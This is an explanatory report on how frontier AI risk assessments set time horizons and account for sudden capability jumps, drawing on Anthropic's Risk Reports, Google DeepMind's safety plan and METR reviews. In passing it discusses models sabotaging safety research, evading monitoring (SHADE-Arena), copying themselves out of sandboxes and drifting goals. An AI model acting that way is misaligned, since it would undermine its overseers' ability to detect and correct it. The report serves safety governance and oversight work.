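# How AI risk assessments use time horizons, and what becomes of sudden jumps in capability

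## What a time horizon and a capability jump mean in a risk assessment

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies build them. A risk assessment of such a model is a written judgement of how likely it is to cause severe harm, given its capabilities and safeguards, with the evidence for that judgement. Because the judgement will go out of date, assessors have to decide how far ahead to look and make some assumption, stated or not, about how quickly the technology will change in that time. If they look a few months ahead and assume steady progress, they may be staying within what anyone can honestly know, but they may also be leaving out the events that would do the most damage.

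### Who writes the assessments, and what rests on them

Developers usually assess their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Subject experts on its staff draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision on any development or release plans that depend on it.

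A Risk Report covers more than a system card, the document that Anthropic issues with each new model. The first Risk Report, from February 2026, covered all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and the security and monitoring around them. It rated four risks. The risk from AI that automates research and speeds it up dangerously was "very low". The risks of sabotage by Anthropic's own models and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons were "very low but not negligible". The risk of help with novel weapons was low, "with substantial uncertainty". The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company raised one rating in August. The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings went from very low to low.

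Outsiders check some of this work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, thought that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR was less critical of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Reviewers work on terms that the company helps set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text, and that it made no redactions.

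The main decision that depends on a risk assessment is whether to release a model. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic had no current plans to release one of its internal models, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also has its own definition of catastrophic risk, with specific thresholds, and Anthropic addresses it in separate documents.

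### How far ahead an assessment looks

The assessment period, often called the time horizon, is the stretch of calendar time, or the set of models, that a risk assessment's conclusions are meant to cover. METR uses "time horizon" for the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI has a given chance of success, usually 50%. This report calls that the task-length measure. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes on this measure. The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone or how far into the future a risk assessment applies.

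The shortest assessment periods run until the next report or the next model. Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. In practice, readers rely on this snapshot until the next report replaces it three to six months later. If Anthropic finds in the meantime that it has a significantly more dangerous model in internal use, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. An assessment period can also be defined by a set of models instead of dates. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set out the conditions under which its conclusions would extend to a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Such a period lasts as long as new models stay similar enough to the old one, which might be two weeks or a year.

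Other periods cover a fixed number of years, such as the years up to 2030, however many models appear in that time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches highly skilled people across most kinds of mental work), Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore favour safeguards that developers can add quickly to present methods. They use the date to decide what to work on, but the plan covers only capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", meaning the next few steps up in size. If AI begins to speed up AI research, several such steps could happen in a short time.

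Some claims concern an open "long term" and have no end date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry work this way. One of them applies once AI could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, whether that happens next spring or in 2045.

The harm under study can extend past the end of the assessment period. The sabotage that Anthropic rated in February includes a model quietly altering the results of safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely years later. An assessment that covers three months can count all of that harm if the model acts within those three months.

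### Jumps over time and jumps over inputs

A jump, or discontinuity, is a rise in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts defines it in much the same way in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, and adds that deciding how to extend the earlier trend takes judgement. The definition also doesn't specify whether progress is measured against time or against inputs, which are the computing power, data and research effort that go into building a system.

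The choice can determine whether there is a jump at all. The table below shows an invented series of five models from one company. The score could be a capability index, which is a single number computed from many standard tests.

| Model | Released | Inputs (model A = 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 1 | 100 |
| B | July, year 1 | 2 | 110 |
| C | January, year 2 | 4 | 120 |
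| D | July, year 2 | 64 | 160 |
| E | January, year 3 | 128 | 170 |

Up to model C, the company doubles its inputs every six months, and the score rises 10 points each time. Then it raises a lot of money and multiplies its inputs by sixteen for model D. The score rises 40 points in six months instead of the 10 expected from the trend, so D looks like a jump when scores are plotted against time. But if they are plotted against inputs, with each doubling an equal step, the line is straight from A to E, because multiplying inputs by sixteen is four doublings, each worth 10 points.

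The reverse is also possible. Suppose C's successor had used the same inputs as C but scored 130 because of a lucky discovery. The calendar graph would show an ordinary half-year of progress, while the input graph would show a vertical jump.

Someone who knew about the money could have predicted D's score before training began, but not someone who watched only the release dates. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity applies only to inputs, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that they do not rely on any limit to the speed of progress in calendar time. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* similarly distinguishes real time from learning effort. Its example is the jump made by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that learned to play board games, which is much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort.

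A feedback loop, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, makes it even harder to tell a jump from continuous progress. AI Impacts points out that such a loop is not strictly a jump, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but that it could look much like one from the outside. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* gave the example of an AI that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to far beyond any human's in 24 hours. That rise is continuous, but the commenter could see no practical difference between it and a true break. The essay's author replied that a developer with fast enough oversight could still halt the training partway. This is a fair reply, but the oversight would have to be in place before the 24 hours begin.

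### Smooth curves that look abrupt

Testers can also see a jump where there is none on either axis, because they test too rarely. Suppose the best available model's score, month by month over a year, is 100, 101, 102, 104, 106, 109, 112, 116, 120, 125, 130, 136, 142. No month's gain exceeds the previous month's by more than one point. But the testers have results only for the start, month two and month four, which are 100, 102 and 106. They draw a straight line from the first to the last, at 1.5 points a month, and expect 118 at month twelve. When they next test, at month twelve, they find 142, which is 24 points more than they expected.

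The surprise comes partly from the gap in testing and partly from extrapolating in a straight line. A tester who noticed that the second two-month gain was 2 points larger than the first, and extended that pattern, would have predicted 142 exactly. But three results are weak evidence for a curve, and most people would have drawn a straight line. *Continuity Assumptions* says that a steep but continuous slope looks like a step "in low resolution".

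Gaps of this kind are common. METR says on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its task-length measurements, that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some releases. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality work.

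A test that has become too easy for models can cause the opposite error by hiding a real jump. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In August 2026, Axios quoted Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### The size of a jump

The size of a jump is easier to understand in years of progress at the earlier rate than in points on an unfamiliar scale. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, includes an example. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. By the same calculation, model D in the table is a jump of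 a year and a half, because 40 points is two years of progress at the old rate and it arrived in half a year. The false jump in the monthly series would be 16 months.

AI Impacts classed jumps worth more than ten years of progress as moderate and those worth more than a hundred as large. These cut-offs are sensible for studying the history of technology over centuries, but a jump worth four months is only one-thirtieth of the smaller cut-off.

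The same jump is a serious matter for an assessment that has to last six months. Suppose an assessment published in January is meant to hold until July, and its authors have judged the models they expect by then. If a four-month jump happens in the first week, the capabilities they expected in July appear in early March, and by July the models are where they had expected them to be in November. Any safeguard scheduled to be ready just in time is four months late. A five-year assessment has more slack, because a single jump of this size uses up only a fifteenth of the period.

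A four-month jump is also hard to detect. In METR's long-run trend, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every six to seven months, so four months of progress increases that length by about half. The error bars on a single model's result have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. METR notes that comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise. Even so, a jump large enough to upset a six-month assessment can be too small to distinguish from noise in a single measurement.

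Years of earlier progress can be used to measure a lasting change of pace as well as a single jump. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, defined as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. If a baseline year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double pace brings a gain of about 9 × 9, or 81-fold. No single month has to stand out, but after six months at that pace the models are six months ahead of the old trend.

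### How a scenario drops out of an assessment

A tail scenario is an unlikely course of events that would do very great harm. For example, a company trains a model in March that turns out to be two years ahead of the trend, and the company's safeguards are not ready. This scenario can be missing from a risk assessment written in January for quite different reasons.

The March model may fall outside the assessment's stated scope, perhaps because the assessment covers only models that existed in January. An assessment can also exclude a subject, as Shah and colleagues do when they leave new risks from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to future work. Because these exclusions are stated, readers can check whether anyone else covers what was left out.

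A risk assessment may instead mention the scenario and give it no weight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists, among the limitations of its misalignment section, the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Such an entry carries no weight if removing it would leave the rating, the safeguards and the date of the next test unchanged. This is difficult to check when ratings are given in words, because nobody can work out how much any one scenario contributed to "low". The same test applies to warnings elsewhere. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), by the Associated Press, reported that the company had told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. That warning by itself alters no safety decision. OpenAI, by contrast, gave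 weight to a mere possibility when it slowed the release of Astra over a capability that it could not rule out.

Authors may also rule out a sudden jump by assumption. If they calculate risk by extending the trend, the result cannot include a model two years ahead of it. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed one group of its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy, a buffer for a further sixfold scaling-up. It judged the lapse a minimal risk at a time when "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need quantitative predictions later. That judgement was based on smooth improvement, so it did not account for a sudden jump. Readers could dispute the assumption because Anthropic stated it. When authors leave it unstated, a sudden jump may not appear anywhere in the text, and readers have to reconstruct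 the reasoning to notice the omission.

A shorter assessment period excludes later events, but a jump in capability next month would still fall within it. Authors can exclude even that jump by covering only existing models. Their rating then describes only the day they made it, and nobody should rely on it to hold until the next report.

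## The case for planning on gradual progress

Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly assumes that one kind of sudden jump won't happen, and gives reasons for this assumption. If the reasons are good, a developer can put off work on many frightening scenarios without being reckless.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will improve "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They call this approximate continuity. It also assumes that the inputs themselves grow fairly gradually, so a leap like model D's in the previous section, which came from a sixteenfold rise in inputs, would not contradict it.

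The assumption also applies only to general capabilities, meaning competence across many kinds of task, so it is consistent with a model suddenly learning to solve one type of puzzle.

Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that AI able to do expert-level AI research would cause a large jump in capability over calendar time, which the assumption permits. They would still expect capability to rise smoothly relative to inputs such as research effort, because the automated researchers add to that effort.

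A footnote covers progress that has no single break but speeds up drastically relative to inputs. In the same invented series of models, each doubling of inputs added 10 points. If the next three doublings added 15, 25 and 45 points, the curve would have no single break, but Shah and colleagues would still count it as a jump if the acceleration were drastic enough to have the same consequences. They don't say how drastic it would have to be.

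To get a date from this assumption, an assessor needs a separate forecast of how fast the inputs will grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, provides one. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far. Multiplied together, these give an 11.25-fold yearly rise in "effective compute", which the report rounds down to tenfold. If each of the "next several scales" that the safety plan covers is a tenfold increase, three of them would take three years at this pace, or eighteen months if automated research raised the pace to a hundredfold a year.

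### What the assumption allows a developer to do

If approximate continuity holds, developers can extend current trends to anticipate some of what later models will do. A developer that sees its models getting better at cyberattacks can improve its detection of misuse before the next model arrives. It can also strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. Shah and colleagues don't expect a company to spot every capability by itself, and they value gradual release partly because users will find what the testers missed.

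Gradual progress also lets a developer learn from mistakes while they are still small. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* gives deception as an example. If progress is continuous, no single training step turns a model that is bad at deceiving people into one that can kill them. An intermediate model would try to deceive people and do it badly, which would give researchers something to experiment on and may convince people who had dismissed the danger.

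Most importantly, planning on gradual progress allows planners to defer some risks altogether. Shah and colleagues justify this through what they call an evidence dilemma. For ordinary risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. But harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole have to be prevented before the first one occurs. Precautions against a danger that nobody yet understands, however, rest on thin evidence and may be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues propose working now on risks that foreseeable improvements could bring about, and leaving the rest until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved.

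Along with the new risks from superintelligence, Shah and colleagues defer the risks of an AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that training produces). They also defer goal drift, in which a model learns so much while running that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. In April 2025 they judged that models' ability to learn in this way was still much too weak for this to happen, and they recommended monitoring it so that developers would notice when the risk became plausible. Deferring these risks therefore requires someone to keep watching for them. It also requires safety research to speed up whenever capabilities research does, as Shah and colleagues themselves say.

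If progress is gradual, a developer can sometimes rely on an old test instead of running a new one. In an interview recorded in December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Rohin Shah, speaking for himself and not for Google, argued against requiring dangerous-capability tests before every release. A developer can set an alarm threshold well below the level at which it thinks a model becomes dangerous, then rely on results from the previous model or the previous month. Suppose danger begins at a score of 80 and the alarm threshold is 60. If last month's model scored 55 and a new model normally adds up to 10 points, the untested model should score no more than 65, which may be past the alarm threshold but is still at least 15 points below the danger level. The argument depends on gains staying within those 10 points. A jump of 25 points would bring the model to the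 danger level before anyone had tested it.

Shah said that Google DeepMind had worked this way since the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version. In this report's terms, the buffer lets an assessment period cover models that did not exist when the assessors did their work.

### How much surprise the plan can absorb

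Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general, so their case does not depend on every forecast coming true.

People who plan on gradual progress consider an improvement too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. They accept that smaller improvements may carry some risk, but the harms they worry about most require complex plans, and an unreliable model will fail partway through. For example, a plan with twenty steps and a 90% chance of success at each one works only about 12% of the time. But at 99% per step, the plan works 82% of the time, which weakens their argument because few testers would call a gain of nine points in a basic skill a jump, yet it makes a poor plan fairly dependable. Even at 90% per step, an attacker who can freely try ten times without anyone noticing has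 about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once.

Surprises must also be rare enough for a developer to handle each one with a reasonable amount of resources. Shah and colleagues consider emergency work too resource-intensive to be a general strategy. It can also be slow. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company has to produce one set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, so a change intended to improve safety can make the model fail several other requirements. Filters outside the model are easier to adjust, but they cannot solve every problem.

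A sudden jump in one narrow skill probably leaves a model with other weaknesses that stop it from completing real tasks. This argument is more convincing for a model acting alone than for one helping a malicious user. Someone who already has most of the skills for a cyberattack may need help with only one step, and a model that has improved only at that step could provide it.

Shah and colleagues don't quantify any of these limits, but they say the most worrying risks would surprise developers only if performance jumped from chance level to above 90% in one step.

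The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be. Suppose again that danger begins at a score of 80. If forecasts of the next model's score are never off by more than 5 points, the developer can wait to apply full protection until it forecasts 75. If they can be off by 50, it needs full protection for every model forecast to score 30 or more, and most of those would not be dangerous. Shah and colleagues conclude that if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be unaffordable.

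This explains why a company would want progress to be predictable, but it is not evidence that it is. A developer that could not maintain the margin could instead train its next model with a smaller increase in inputs, which would reduce the size of any unexpected jump in capability.

### Why many small problems should make progress smooth

The theoretical argument for continuity starts with the effort going into AI, which Shah and colleagues put at billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers. A field that large divides into many streams of work, each on its own subproblem. The effect of a breakthrough in one stream on overall progress depends on how the subproblems fit together.

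Some of a system's components are complements, meaning that the system needs progress on all of them. Suppose a system has five components that score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 55, and it performs only as well as the weakest. If a breakthrough lifts the third component from 52 to 90, the system still scores 50, because the weakest component has not improved.

Other subproblems are substitutes, meaning a gain on one can make up for a lack of progress on another. Total progress is then roughly a sum, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If a hundred subproblems contribute equally and independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as any one of them does. Researchers also go after the easiest gains first, which makes it harder and harder to find a single insight that transforms even one subproblem.

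The history of AI gives some support to the assumption of gradual progress. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency has improved largely through many incremental changes, and less through breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Shah and colleagues also rely on a survey of past technologies that found large jumps were rare.

### Christiano's argument from slightly worse versions

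The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone builds the real one. This weaker system would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as an extremely intelligent AI would. The stronger system would therefore arrive in a world that was no longer helpless against it.

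"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would feel very fast. Christiano thought that people who expect slow takeoff and people who expect fast takeoff disagreed mostly about the time before powerful AGI exists. Those who expect fast takeoff think something will make weaker systems much less useful.

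A weaker version of an AI system can give risk assessors a warning and a chance to practise, but it serves as a warning only if people build it, use it and pay attention to it. A new method often starts out worse than the established one, so it attracts little money, and hardly anybody watches its weaker versions. Once it pulls ahead, developers can move all their computing power to it at once, and it may then improve very quickly.

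Christiano thought slow takeoff more likely, but he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises his long debate with the fast-takeoff theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. That figure concerns speed over time, so it is not an estimate of how likely approximate continuity is to fail. But it is far too high to treat fast takeoff as a tail scenario, so even someone who accepted Christiano's whole position would want a plan for it.

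### Where one breakthrough could change everything

The argument from complements works when the components are at about the same level. Suppose instead that four of them score 90 and the fifth scores 50. The system still scores 50, but a breakthrough that raises the fifth component to 90 now raises the whole system to 90. The earlier progress on the other four, which the bottleneck had hidden, shows up all at once. A model might be very good at chemistry and coding but unable to stay on task for more than an hour. Fixing that one fault could make it much more capable at nearly everything.

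Shah and colleagues consider a very similar argument, which they find the most compelling of those for future jumps: a certain level of coherence in reasoning might unlock many abilities "all at once". They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, yet jumps in them are rare. They also point to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This helps only once models reach a certain size, but that size is just the point where the new method overtakes the old one. Average performance with the new method improves smoothly both below and above that size.

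The chain-of-thought example supports gradual progress, because when two smooth curves cross, the rate of improvement changes but the level doesn't jump. It doesn't show what happens when a true bottleneck is removed. The better argument there is probably that a visible bottleneck attracts researchers, who tend to reduce it gradually. That makes a large release of hidden progress less likely, though a single idea could still remove the last obstacle.

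The argument from substitutes has a different weak point, which is its need for independence. Shah and colleagues claim only that progress on different subproblems is "at least partially decorrelated". How much of the averaging survives depends on the word "partially". For n equal streams, each with spread σ and with a correlation of ρ between any two, the spread of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

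With a hundred independent streams this gives a tenth of σ, as above. With a correlation of only 0.25 it gives about half of σ, and adding more streams cannot bring it below half. Some correlation is likely, because a better way of training a general-purpose model improves its coding, mathematics and biology together.

A change of paradigm would weaken both arguments. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as learning and search, driven by more computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms. A replacement could bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress, and they accept that they would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They don't expect this soon, because current methods have a large lead in expertise and investment, are still producing results (which reduces the incentive to look elsewhere), and have no mature rival that shows similar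 promise. Their detailed forecast of continued progress extends only to 2030. They also describe a milder case, which they consider unlikely but don't rule out, in which a radically different training technique stays within the paradigm but starts well above the old trend.

### Smooth progress that is too fast

Suppose that approximate continuity is exactly right. Safeguards could still fall behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple way to express this, as a gap G between what AI can do and what people can control:

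G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even without a sudden jump. If capability rises by 10 points a month and control by 7, the gap grows by 36 points in a year. According to the same analysis, a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because the gap may still be small or may never reach a dangerous level.

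Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to Mount Everest, whose surface is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The comparison comes from a discussion of a model by Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Shah and colleagues, who also cite the model, note that effective compute increases ten-thousandfold over those three years. That is just over twentyfold a year, or about twice the current rate estimated by Genewein and colleagues. The change need not look like a jump on a graph of inputs, even though all of it would fit within a five-year assessment period.

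Google DeepMind's answer is to use AI to speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Shah expects this to be feasible for technical work, which resembles capabilities research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah was much less confident about governance work, because it calls for different skills and governments may not want to hand it to AI.

### Limits that Shah and colleagues concede

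Some jumps in capability need hardly any new inputs. Elicitation, the practice of getting a model to show what it can do through better prompts, tools or light additional training, can add a good deal of capability with little computing power. A developer can decide when to introduce a method it has found, but someone outside the company might find one that works on a model already in public use. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing", because users everywhere would suddenly have capabilities that had never gone through safety testing. This is difficult for an assessment to handle, whatever its time horizon, because the model is the same one that the assessors approved.

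Many apparent jumps in capability disappear when researchers choose another metric, such as one that gives credit for partly correct answers. This is only partly reassuring, because the harm may depend on the ability that jumps. In the twenty-step plan, success per step rose smoothly from 90% to 99%, but success on the whole plan rose from 12% to 82%, and the harm comes from completing the whole plan. A smooth metric also helps forecasters only if they know in advance to use it. Shah and colleagues admit that researchers may find the metric only after the jump has surprised them, which would make the choice a case of hindsight bias.

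They also admit that no theory rules out discontinuous gains. Overall, they judge the evidence for approximate continuity to be "relatively robust", based on the record so far and the weakness of the opposing arguments.

### Google DeepMind's position in 2026

Shah put it more strongly in the December 2025 interview. Asked whether a model far more capable than anyone expected might appear in the next couple of years, Shah called it "pretty unlikely", because AI development has now provided enough examples of smooth progress. Shah expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to be very fast over time but still gradual relative to computing power and labour.

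Shah did not extend this confidence to a model's character. Whether a model is inclined to do harm depends on details of the last stages of training, and small changes there could have large effects from one model to the next. An old assessment can therefore be wrong about what the next model will try to do, even if it is still right about the model's capabilities. So Shah wants tests before release wherever a safety argument relies on a model's good behaviour.

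The company has since reaffirmed the plan as a whole. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the 2025 paper "remains the best place" to read their team's overall vision. They announced no change to the continuity assumption, although Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had jumped above the earlier trend in capability over time three months before. The team used to prefer alignment methods that might one day work for superintelligence, but it now does more work on current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions end up driving AI research.

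Other Google DeepMind staff have been more guarded about extrapolation. *From AGI to ASI*, which shares several authors with the 2025 plan, lists paradigm shifts as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues also warn that under exponential or faster growth, margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions. Their warning is compatible with smooth progress relative to inputs, but it means trend lines are a weaker guide over several years than over several months.

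Shah and Farquhar describe one check on the pace of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their team developed the method behind it with the research group Epoch AI, mainly to detect acceleration. To detect jumps relative to inputs as well as over time, a tester would also need to know how much computing power and research effort went into each model. Developers often keep those figures private, so Shah and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the computing power behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when they looked for past jumps.

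## The case for short assessment periods with stated limits

An assessor who doesn't know how fast AI will improve can avoid part of the problem by not looking very far ahead. If one forecast has effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) growing tenfold a year and another has it growing a hundredfold, the two differ by a factor of 100,000 after five years but only about 1.8 after three months. An assessor who writes a new assessment every three months, and lists in each one the events that would make it unreliable sooner, depends much less on which forecast is right.

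This works only if somebody notices when a listed event happens, so the choice of events matters a lot. AI companies first drew up such lists in 2023, and the main event they chose was an increase in effective compute.

### The first triggers, in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic promised in September 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable, a promise it restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). To detect when a model was approaching that capability, it committed to running tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) and new tools.

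OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

| Developer | Increase in effective compute that triggered tests | Time to reach it at tenfold growth a year | Safety margin |
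|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.6 months | at least 2×, implied |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 7.2 months | 6×, stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.3 months | at least 6×, implied |

The times in the table use the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. At that rate, Anthropic's three-month rule would have prompted a test well before its compute rule did.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. A model just below the warning threshold could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger. At tenfold a year, growing by that remaining factor would take about two months, which is the time left to run the tests and strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no such figure, but their margins had to be at least as wide as their testing intervals,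 or a model could pass one test and be dangerous by the next.

These margins are measured in compute, but the harm comes from capability. A sixfold margin is adequate if capability rises steadily over that range, but it gives no protection if the dangerous skill appears within the first doubling. The early frameworks therefore relied on capability rising roughly continuously with compute. They also required someone to work out what a model can do with one-sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. This is hard when nobody has built the dangerous model, so it is not very surprising that Anthropic's own tests fell short on this point in 2024.

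When Anthropic revised the policy that October, it kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month rule with one based on six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

### What replaced the compute multiples

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months and does not use a compute multiple to trigger re-testing. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, the 30-day deadline runs from the day Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be some time after staff start using it. The next Risk Report must also review past decisions to use such models internally that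 nobody would otherwise have reviewed.

Much now depends on the word "significantly". A fourfold trigger is crude, but anyone with the figures can check whether a model has reached it. The company itself makes the judgement about capability, which can take in things that a compute figure misses. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends strong arguments instead. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

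One number remains. The threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly have caused much of the speed-up. If models cross this threshold, Anthropic plans stronger safeguards, and it must get an outside review if the public version of its report is heavily redacted.

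Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the 2025 versions of its safety framework, it committed to testing its most powerful models regularly, and to testing any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

### Conditions in the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives much more detail about when readers should stop relying on its conclusions. A table in the part on sabotage lists thirteen claims on which the argument depends, with examples of circumstances that would cast doubt on each "in the absence of further investigation and evidence".

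One of the thirteen claims is that progress is gradual and that no single release brings a dramatic improvement. Models are first pretrained to predict text and later trained by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and learn from the scores they receive. The claim would be in doubt if a new model's reinforcement learning included at least five times as many attempts, called episodes, as the previous model's, or if its pretraining brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power.

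If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it takes roughly eight months to grow fivefold, so ordinary progress would not trigger the condition before the next six-month report was due. At a hundredfold a year, fivefold growth would take about four months, and the condition could apply while the report was still current.

Before it releases a model, Anthropic will know how many episodes it used, and it can plan the number before training starts. The condition therefore works well for jumps caused by a sudden increase in inputs. In the invented series of five models, the developer of model D would have known months ahead that the claim was about to fail. The condition works less well for a jump relative to inputs. A better method of reinforcement learning might teach a model far more in the same number of episodes, and a count of episodes would not show the improvement.

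Another gap is that each new model is compared with the previous deployed model the report covers, and a new model that meets the conditions can itself be covered and become the next baseline. Three consecutive fourfold increases would multiply to a 64-fold increase, though each step would stay below the fivefold threshold.

A separate condition reduces this problem by measuring progress from a fixed baseline, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on its alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals and habits. Anthropic would doubt that the audit still worked if a new model's reasoning improved on that baseline by at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Small improvements count towards this total even if they are spread over many releases.

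The allowance of three months' progress would run out in three months at the early-2025 pace, and in six weeks at twice that pace. If a report stayed current for six months, one of its main claims would therefore be in doubt for at least half that time, unless Anthropic did more work in the meantime. By Anthropic's own measure, the shorter end of its three-to-six-month range is much easier to defend than the longer end.

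Some of the other conditions are precise enough for an outsider with access to the figures to check. Anthropic would reconsider if a new method cut a model's failure rate on any of its tests of sabotage skills to less than half that of Opus 4.6. It would be concerned by a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful task without being noticed. It would also doubt its monitoring if a model worked in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of the model's behaviour. Other conditions are more open to argument, such as a "qualitatively different reasoning mechanism" that moves much more of a model's reasoning out of readable text.

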